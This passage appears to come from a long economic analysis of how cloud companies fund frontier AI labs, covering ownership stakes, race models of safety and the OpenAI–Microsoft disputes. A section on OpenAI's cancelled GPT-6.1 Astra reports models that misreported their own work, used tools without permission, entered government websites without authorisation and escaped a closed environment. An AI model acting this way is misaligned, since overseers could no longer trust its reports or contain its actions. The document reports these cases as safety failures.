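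Even in the middle row, the lab may not get funded. If the shares are worth 2, the company that pays comes out 1 ahead, while each of the others comes out 3 ahead. All three have a reason to wait for another to pay, and the lab could run out of money in the meantime. Rivalry makes each company less willing to pay here, because paying gives its competitors the same models.

Compute sales can break the deadlock. Suppose the lab spends 80 per cent of the 4 on its backer's servers and the backer earns an extra 40 cents on each dollar. The backer gets back 1.28, so it would invest even if it thought the shares were worthless. If other customers would have rented half of those chips anyway, it gets back 0.64, and the shares need to be worth at least 0.36. In a severe shortage, other customers would have rented all of the chips, so the backer gets back nothing and the shares must be worth at least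 1.

This helps explain why investors tie their money to computing contracts. Once anyone can sell a lab's models, the main benefits a backer can still keep to itself are supplying the lab's chips and owning its shares. Amazon's remaining payments to Anthropic depend on computing milestones, and several companies in the FTC study considered their investments and cloud contracts linked.

Amazon paid OpenAI $50 billion in 2026. Google owned none of OpenAI in Siegler's March estimate and is not known to have bought a stake since, yet it began offering OpenAI's models about four months after Amazon did. That is much like free-riding, although Google's preview was far more limited than Amazon's service.

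Amazon did get other benefits from its investment. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, Amazon's stake of about 5 per cent was worth roughly $60 billion, and OpenAI had signed contracts to rent far more of Amazon's computing. Amazon also had a head start in selling the models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 1 December that, in less than six months, its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. But fast growth is to be expected when starting from zero, and neither Amazon nor OpenAI had published figures for the extra business when Google's deal was announced.

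The free-riding model alone predicts that cloud investment would fall as exclusivity ended, yet cloud companies invested more in 2026 than in any other year. Expected gains on shares and compute can explain this, but the financing claim gives a different motive, that each cloud company needed a leading model to offer its customers. By 2026 a cloud company could meet that need with a sales agreement alone.

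The cloud companies' own statements also support this. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's dealings with resellers and other partners, as saying there "isn't one model to rule them all". At the time, Amazon offered more than a hundred models. Google's service offers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google side by side, according to *Google Cloud Adds Three OpenAI Models in Private Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service also competes on convenience, with a single bill and a promise not to train models on customers' business data.

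Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage will go to whoever best handles a company's data, governance and costs. He did not think selling OpenAI's models would necessarily hurt Gemini, since customers pay Google for its cloud whichever model they choose. If he is right, cloud companies will keep competing but will have less reason to finance labs.

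### Owning part of a competitor

Cloud companies own shares in labs whose models compete with their own. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analyses such stakes by separating financial interest from corporate control. A financial interest is a right to part of another firm's profit, which changes how the owner runs its own business. Control is the ability to influence the other firm's decisions. A full merger brings both, but a partial stake can bring one without the other.

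Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic and sells Gemini in competition with Claude. Suppose Google loses a customer who would have brought it $1 of profit. The diversion rate is the share of lost customers who go to a particular competitor. If half of Gemini's lost customers choose Claude, and Anthropic earns the same $1 from each, Google expects to recover

14% × 1/2 × $1 = $0.07

Google therefore loses 93 cents instead of a dollar and has slightly less reason to compete for the customer. Suppose that Gemini costs $100 and that Google and Anthropic each make $50 on a sale. Google would expect to recover $3.50 for each customer it lost, so it would set its price as if each customer cost $3.50 more to serve. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and Anthropic's price stays the same, Google would charge $1.75 more. If it owned all of Anthropic, it would charge $12.50 more.

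The diversion rate and the equal margins are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out what Google earns by supplying Anthropic. If Google makes another 20 cents on chips and marketplace fees for every $1 Anthropic makes, it recovers 17 cents of each lost dollar instead of 7, so a supply contract can soften competition more than a stake does.

The same arithmetic shows whether a part-owner would benefit from the lab's survival. If Anthropic were making $100 of profit and then closed, and half of its customers moved to Gemini, Google would gain $50 but lose $14 as a shareholder and $20 as a supplier, leaving it $16 better off. If Google had been making $40 as a supplier instead of $20, it would be $4 worse off. If only 5 per cent of Anthropic's customers moved to Amazon's in-house models, Amazon would gain $5 and lose about $15 on its shares alone. A cloud company whose in-house models attract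 few customers is thus a more dependable backer than one with a strong model, which suggests that depending on Google alone was riskier for Anthropic than depending on Amazon alone.

If Google controlled Anthropic while owning only 14 per cent of it, Google would gain 86 cents from every $1 of profit it moved from Anthropic to itself, whereas an owner of the whole company would gain nothing. Partial ownership with full control can therefore harm a lab more than a merger would. Google's shares carry no votes, and the CMA found in 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, so the relevant calculation is the one for financial interest without control.

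Hunold and Schluetter extend the analysis to firms that buy from each other. They assume that a shareholder's influence makes a company take the shareholder's aims into account, much as if the company owned part of the shareholder. Under that assumption, a supplier owning part of its customer can have much the same effect as the customer owning part of the supplier. A lab under its chip supplier's influence might accept higher prices, or keep using that supplier's chips when others were better. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX at once, which is evidence against strong influence by any one of them.

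Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company's stakes in the two labs differ greatly in size. The last column of the table shows how much each cloud company gains or loses, as a shareholder, when $1 of profit moves from Anthropic to OpenAI. The stakes are approximate.

| | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15% | 5% | Loses 10 cents |
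| Microsoft | 1% | 23% | Gains 22 cents |
| Google | 14% | None known | Loses 14 cents |

As shareholders, Amazon still wants Anthropic to win customers from OpenAI, and Microsoft wants the reverse. Shared ownership would soften competition between the labs only if the labs' managers took their shareholders' other investments into account. In Salop and O'Brien's framework, the weight that Anthropic's managers give to $1 of OpenAI's profit, compared with $1 of their own, is

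sum of (each shareholder's influence × its stake in OpenAI) ÷ sum of (each shareholder's influence × its stake in Anthropic)

The weight is about 23 cents if influence is proportional to shares and all other shareholders are too small to matter. It drops to 15 cents if another shareholder with no stake in OpenAI holds 15 per cent of Anthropic. It is zero if the cloud companies have no influence because their shares carry no votes.

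The result depends almost entirely on what one assumes about investors' influence over the labs. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, warns that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control, and that the policy debate has advanced further than the theory. The official evidence is strongest for Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but Microsoft has almost no financial reason to protect Anthropic. Amazon has substantial interests in both labs, but its 5 per cent of OpenAI is unlikely to make Anthropic's managers compete less hard against OpenAI, their main competitor.

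### Research that a customer pays for

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model in 1994 of a research unit working for a customer that could use its discovery. Nobody can describe the discovery in a contract beforehand, and the customer cannot check how hard the researchers work, so the two sides can agree only on who will own the result. The researchers have little reason to work hard if the customer owns it. Owning it themselves lets them bargain for a share of its value, but the customer then expects a smaller return on its investment.

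Suppose a discovery would be worth 10 to a cloud company and has a 30 per cent chance of success if the cloud company owns it. The cloud company then expects to gain 3. If the lab owns it and works harder, the chance might rise to 80 per cent. The two sides would split the expected value of 8 equally, so the cloud company would get 4 and would prefer to give up ownership.

If the chance rises only to 50 per cent, they would split an expected 5. Lab ownership is still better for the two together, but the cloud company would get only 2.5, so it would rather keep the 3. A lab with money could pay it 0.5 or more to give up ownership, but a poor lab could not. But if several cloud companies were bidding, even a poor lab could keep ownership, and the winner would pay up to 2.5 in advance for its half of the expected value.

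In this model, rivalry affects the terms a lab gets, and therefore its independence, more directly than it affects the number of labs. That fits the history reasonably well. OpenAI accepted exclusivity in 2019, when no other known offer came close to Microsoft's, and got looser terms as it found other investors. Anthropic had two cloud backers and kept its freedom to use either. Josh Lerner and Robert Merges similarly found in 1998 that young biotechnology firms short of money tended to give their larger partners more control.

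But Aghion and Tirole's model assumes a research unit with no money of its own, a single customer and a single discovery. Microsoft was never OpenAI's only possible customer, both labs sell a series of models to millions of people, and by late 2026 neither lab was penniless.

### How many labs the market can support

Other economists have studied how many labs could cover their own costs, rather than who will fund them. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal, and they expected each additional use of it to cost very little, so the producer with the most users has the lowest average cost. They expected one or a few leading producers, with intense competition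 among less capable models. Brookings, the research institute that published the paper, receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, and says that donations did not influence the findings.

An example shows how this limits the number of labs. Suppose staying at the frontier costs each lab 5 a year, and a single lab would earn 20 before that cost. Competition lowers prices, so two labs would earn a combined 16 and three would earn a combined 12.

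| Labs | Each lab earns | Cost of staying at the frontier | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The market supports two labs. It still supports two if earnings and costs both double, but a third becomes profitable if earnings double and costs stay the same. The number of labs therefore depends on whether demand grows faster than the cost of competing.

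Cloud money can change the number of labs only by supporting one that is close to breaking even. The third lab loses 1 a year, and a cloud company that gained 3 from having its models to sell would cover that loss. A fourth lab would probably lose more than any backer would pay. The two existing labs can support themselves in the long run, but they may need funding in the years before their sales arrive. OpenAI was at that stage in 2019, and Anthropic was in 2023.

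There were still only about five frontier developers in late 2026, which does not contradict Vipra and Korinek. Their assumption that models are cheap to run has held up less well. Computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That figure includes training, but Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. If each new customer needs many more chips, a large lab has less of a cost advantage over a small one, and the market can support more labs.

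*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues almost the opposite, that no lab has a lasting advantage because free, open models have caught up. The paper supports this with examples and not a formal model. OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, and improved GPT-5 more afterwards. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which makes it cheaper to train and run. So costs need not rise with every generation, although OpenAI's total computing power still grew at least threefold in 2025.

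Grogan expected the labs' valuations to collapse along with the circular spending that supported them. Eight months later Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public, and the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. Grogan also divided the industry into two blocs, with Microsoft backing OpenAI and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic, but Microsoft and Amazon had each already invested in both labs.

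The paper's argument about incentives is stronger. An ordinary investor pushes a start-up to spend less on computing. A cloud company that owns shares in a lab and also sells it compute has less reason to push for lower spending, because it profits from that spending. This difference in incentives matters less when compute is scarce.

When chips are plentiful, however, such backing could raise the cost of competing for every lab. In the example above, if well-funded labs drove the yearly cost from 5 to 9, two labs earning 8 each would both lose money, and the market would support only one without outside help. Cloud companies might then be funding a second lab that needs their support because their own money had raised the cost of competing.

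## Whether funding several labs speeds up a race

An extra lab gives customers more choice and pushes prices down. It may also make AI more dangerous, if competition leads developers to train and release models with too little testing. A race here means a contest in which developers give up some care to finish first. A lab can move faster without racing in this sense, for example by doubling its safety work along with its chips.

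Funding from cloud companies could worsen a race by adding a competitor or by increasing the pressure on each lab to earn revenue sooner. Theorists have mostly studied the number of competitors. The evidence on revenue pressure comes from testimony and private messages.

### How extra teams reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model, which researchers still cite, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

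The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

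Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s·e, so the cut gains it ε·s·e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

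s = μ/(n·e)

with a maximum of 1. If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster. Three teams choose about 0.67, and four choose 0.5, so the AI that wins causes a disaster half the time. The extra teams matter because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its victory unsafe. The advantage it gets from cutting corners stays the same.

Enmity matters as much as numbers. If e falls to 0.5, four teams go back to complete safety.

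### When more teams do not raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know everyone's. The table gives results from their formulas with e = 1.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, four teams | μ = 8, two teams | μ = 8, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 60% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
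| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% | 12% | 22% |

Going from two teams to four lowers the risk of disaster only when μ is 8 and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, a team that knows it is strong has little reason to cut corners, so the danger comes from weak teams that gamble. Adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses s = 0.8, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses s = 0.2. Adding teams always raises the risk because it makes a close second more likely.

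AI labs fall between the last two rows. They know their own work in detail and can test one another's public models, but not those still in development. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were equally capable in late 2026, which is the dangerous case if labs know their relative positions.

This suggests that cloud companies' money can add to the danger even when it doesn't add another lab to the race. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck, but real labs can buy some of their capability. If Amazon's and Google's billions moved Anthropic from a distant third to level with OpenAI, both labs had more reason to hurry, whether or not Anthropic would have survived with less money.

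Research on rivalry between states partly supports this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that learning about a rival can reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a state that has fallen behind often leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, provided the two are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

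*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. An independent lab with investors to repay might find this offer harder to accept than a state would, because giving up its most advanced work could put it out of business.

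People do not always behave as cautiously as the laggards in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to take more risks. This suggests that keeping a struggling lab in the race could be dangerous, but giving it enough money to stop struggling could make it more careful. However, a game with small stakes is weak evidence of how a company with thousands of employees would act.

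### How hard each lab races

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

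| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

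N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. The threshold is 5 per cent for two labs and 10.6 per cent for four. Under a common rule it is only 0.25 per cent, because the rule slows every lab equally and none loses its chance at the prize.

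Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at that speed. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption. The other rows show how the result changes with the number of labs. Four and five labs have the same result only because safety work takes a fixed 5 per cent of compute, which caps research at 95 per cent.

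The increase also depends on how the model treats hazard. In the table, the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so with more labs, each is responsible for a smaller part of it and worries less about that part. Gan also tries giving each lab a fixed amount of hazard. The threshold is then 7.5 per cent for two labs, about 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 again for five, so five labs race no harder than two. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, because something could go wrong at more labs.

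Cloud companies may also have made the race less decisive. Gan's κ is lower when customers can easily switch to a later model, and cloud marketplaces make switching easy. Halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe with three labs from 75 to 49 per cent. The OECD found that developers stayed at the frontier of price and quality for only a few months. A lab that expects to lose its lead that quickly has less to gain from a rushed release, though it may also feel that it can never stop racing.

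Giving each lab more money has a different effect from adding labs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Cloud companies have both divided the pool and enlarged it. In the same model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Nobody has measured whether the real industry is above or below it.

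Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may delay a release to learn from their rivals' mistakes. But they rush to release when being first is valuable enough, and a premature release becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms whose capabilities can exceed what is safe. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high, only one of the two equilibria they compare is possible, in which the firms pace themselves because each fears losing its future profits. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is easier to sustain if firms are patient, and harder if they can hide what they have built. An investor who wants revenue quickly would presumably make a firm less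 patient.

These results all depend on the models' assumptions, and none of the papers estimates its model from the behaviour of real labs. The most consistent finding is that much depends on the reward for being first. Most of the models also show that extra competitors usually add to the danger, but the size of the increase, and whether each lab becomes more reckless, depend on modelling choices that no one can yet check against data.

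### Revenue targets and the launch of ChatGPT

The clearest example of a funder pressing a lab for revenue is from OpenAI in 2022. Mira Murati, then its vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at the company cited most that year. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the target was important for "Microsoft's continued investments".

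OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies. This is good evidence that a cloud company's money changed a research lab's priorities, but much weaker evidence of a race in the sense used here, since a lab can hire salespeople without skipping a safety test. The revenue target also doesn't show that competition among cloud companies caused the pressure, because a venture firm about to invest $10 billion might well have asked for revenue too.

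OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman described ChatGPT as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The episode shows weak oversight in a year when the company was under pressure to sell, but nothing in the testimony links the failure to inform the board to Microsoft's target.

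In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month but said the date was flexible. He wrote that the only real reason to hurry was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" that users were getting poor service. He asked if Nadella had a preference, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. Altman answered that it had delayed charging because of legal issues. It was serving 6 million people a day, the most it could manage, and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. The $20 monthly subscription began on 1 February, about a week after Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment.

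Microsoft clearly wanted the money soon, but Altman had his own reason to charge, because a price would have reduced the crowding. Nadella's messages are about a product that was already public, so they show pressure to make money from a model rather than to release one early. OpenAI also delayed charging when its lawyers had a problem, and the messages show no sign that Nadella objected.

By 2026 some of this pressure came from Anthropic's contracts, which tie part of Google's funding to revenue and part of Amazon's to computing capacity. Neither condition rewards Anthropic for holding back a model that fails a safety test.

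However, pressure for revenue does not always speed up research, because chips serving customers cannot train the next model at the same time. Gan's model leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way, so its labs lose nothing when they move chips from customers to research. A real lab that needs revenue might instead move chips from research to customers. That would slow its research for a while, though the revenue could later pay for more chips.

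### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

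The decision followed months of trouble at OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

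A lab in a pure race would have released the model, so the decision not to release it is strong evidence that competition did not override every other concern. It also suggests that ample funding makes it easier for a lab to wait. OpenAI's three largest investors that year had paid in full by early October, and the company raised more money in November, so investors had evidently not abandoned it over the missed release. A lab with a few months' cash left and a funder waiting for revenue would have found the same decision much harder.

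Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI could afford to wait because private investors, especially Amazon, had invested so much in it that year.

Several facts limit what the episode shows. OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and might have lost OpenAI customers and led to lawsuits. OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when many politicians wanted to restrict the industry.

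OpenAI may have given up less by pausing training than it appears, because it was short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in the same month the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity for existing ones. OpenAI could have used any chips freed by a pause and not needed by safety researchers to serve customers.

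### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the opposite view when they started new labs. Altman wanted an alternative to Google. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without it.

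Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a lab publishes its safety methods and competition for staff encourages other labs to adopt them. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can work only if people have several labs to choose between.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a lab in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead several times for its mission. He is defending his own company's existence, and his account of recruiting is anecdotal, although other labs could contradict it if it were wrong. The argument holds only if the care Anthropic adds outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

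Amodei wrote in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he called for companies to slow down together. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general idea within nine hours. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the danger, and wrote that a few unrestrained companies competing for market share and investors' cash were likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf noted that Amodei was winning the race he proposed to slow, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

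In Gan's model, the more labs there are, the larger the prize must be for rivals to match one lab's restraint. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is zero for two labs, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so a prize worth five times a lab's value without it would lead three labs to follow one another's restraint and four to exploit it. A rule that binds every lab avoids the problem, but Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

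A single developer would have nobody to beat, so by Gan's formula it would move as slowly as several labs under a common rule. However, the formula includes only the developer's own losses in a catastrophe, not everyone else's. It also leaves out the danger of one company controlling a very powerful technology. That concentration is a central worry in a separate essay by Amodei, according to Quartz, since power may grow faster than the institutions meant to restrain it. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear when they rejected Musk's terms in 2017. A sole developer's customers and staff also could not leave for a more careful one, and no competing lab could find its mistakes.

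If OpenAI and Anthropic had both fallen behind without cloud companies' backing, Google, xAI and DeepSeek would still have been competing in 2026. In Gan's table, going from five labs to three lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 81 to 75 per cent. The same change has a larger effect in the 2013 model, where the risk falls from 60 to 33 per cent if μ = 2, e = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

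Chinese developers also limit how far American labs can slow down. Amodei argues that Chinese projects will overtake American labs if those labs slow by more than their lead, and Berkowitz found no similar call for restraint in China. An American cloud company that refused to fund a lab would not have directly affected DeepSeek.

Cloud money probably made a larger difference to the race in 2023 and early 2024, when the only frontier labs were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had found a backer, Google might have had a long lead and more time to be careful. It would also have had the dominance that Altman wanted to prevent.

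## Disputes that tested the labs' independence

A lab can pause training, refuse a customer or change its structure only if its backers cannot stop it. Disagreements are the best evidence of this independence, because when a lab and its backers agree, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab is free to act against their wishes or has no reason to. OpenAI and Microsoft had several disagreements between 2019 and 2026. Anthropic has had no such public dispute with Amazon or Google, but its 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft a reason to cut ties with the lab.

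### Microsoft's veto over OpenAI

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in the filings from Musk's lawsuit. These included any change to OpenAI's structure, payments to its investors, a merger and a dissolution. Each needed the consent of investors who had together put in more than half of the money. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent, so it could block any of them. The other investors would have had to add more than $825 million to outvote it.

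Microsoft could use these rights to block a change but not to start one. It had no seat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, and the rights GeekWire describes did not cover choosing a chief executive or releasing a model.

GeekWire reports no case of Microsoft blocking anything in the first few years. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's executives discussed that perception the next month, and Nadella said they should consider Musk's point of view. The meeting notes show that the executives knew how the arrangement looked, but not that they had overruled OpenAI.

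### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors did not consult Microsoft. They had told Mira Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, the night before, and she phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft had by then promised OpenAI $13 billion, but its approval rights did not let it reverse the decision.

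The directors wanted Altman out, while Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers to keep working together, preferably at OpenAI. Microsoft's greatest leverage was that it could hire them itself. Greg Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned the same day, and Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees were saying they would follow. By Saturday evening Microsoft had papers ready to file on Monday morning for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. It estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI, because it would have to match their pay and replace the shares OpenAI had promised them. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

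The board had full authority over OpenAI but could not make employees stay. Microsoft held a licence to the lab's technology and supplied its computing, so researchers who moved there could have continued much the same work, leaving the directors in charge of a company with few employees. But Microsoft's offer to hire them into a new subsidiary put pressure on the board only because so many employees sided with Altman.

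By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on a new board. Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask whether particular candidates were acceptable. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". GeekWire describes this as close to a "shadow veto".

However, Microsoft could not choose who joined the board, though it may have kept some people off it. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, a software executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him. Brad Smith objected that Altman's future would then depend on Summers, whom he thought "too risky". Altman asked whether Microsoft could live with it, and Summers joined the board. The public version of the messages hides the names of people who were not chosen. Every candidate Nadella and Scott suggested is hidden, so apparently none of them won a seat.

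Altman returned that night, which was the result Microsoft most wanted and the one he wanted too. Microsoft had taken his side in a dispute with OpenAI's board. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the non-profit had less control over OpenAI than it appeared to have on paper, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Altman and his staff had been united against Microsoft.

### Six years of contract revisions

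Altman and Microsoft disagreed over the contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2019 | $1 billion | Exclusive right to supply computing, a commercial licence and approval of major decisions |
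| Jan 2025 | Freedom to rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | First refusal on new capacity |
| Oct 2025 | A new corporate structure and an end to first refusal | About 27 per cent of the company, $250 billion of Azure purchases and rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 |
| Apr 2026 | Freedom to sell all its products on any cloud, and a cap on its revenue payments | New products first on Azure, a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and no more revenue payments to OpenAI |

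The October 2025 revision was the first known time OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for something important. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's investments and acquisitions, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion.

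SoftBank was leading a funding round that depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. If Microsoft had refused, OpenAI would have lost SoftBank's money as well as its new structure. Microsoft had no such deadline, so the SoftBank deal temporarily made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI argued mostly over how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The difference mattered because Microsoft was exchanging a claim on OpenAI's capped profits for shares. If that claim were worth $60 billion, for example, it would be 40 per cent of a company worth $150 billion but only 17 per cent of one worth $353 billion. The claim would have gained some value along with the company, but the cap limited how much. In September the companies settled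 on 32.5 per cent for Microsoft, which fell to 27 per cent after OpenAI issued new shares in the SoftBank round. That stake was worth about $135 billion at OpenAI's then valuation of $500 billion.

OpenAI also gave up its board's power to end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that the company had built AGI. An independent panel must now confirm any such declaration, and Microsoft's rights to the technology run through 2032 whatever the panel decides.

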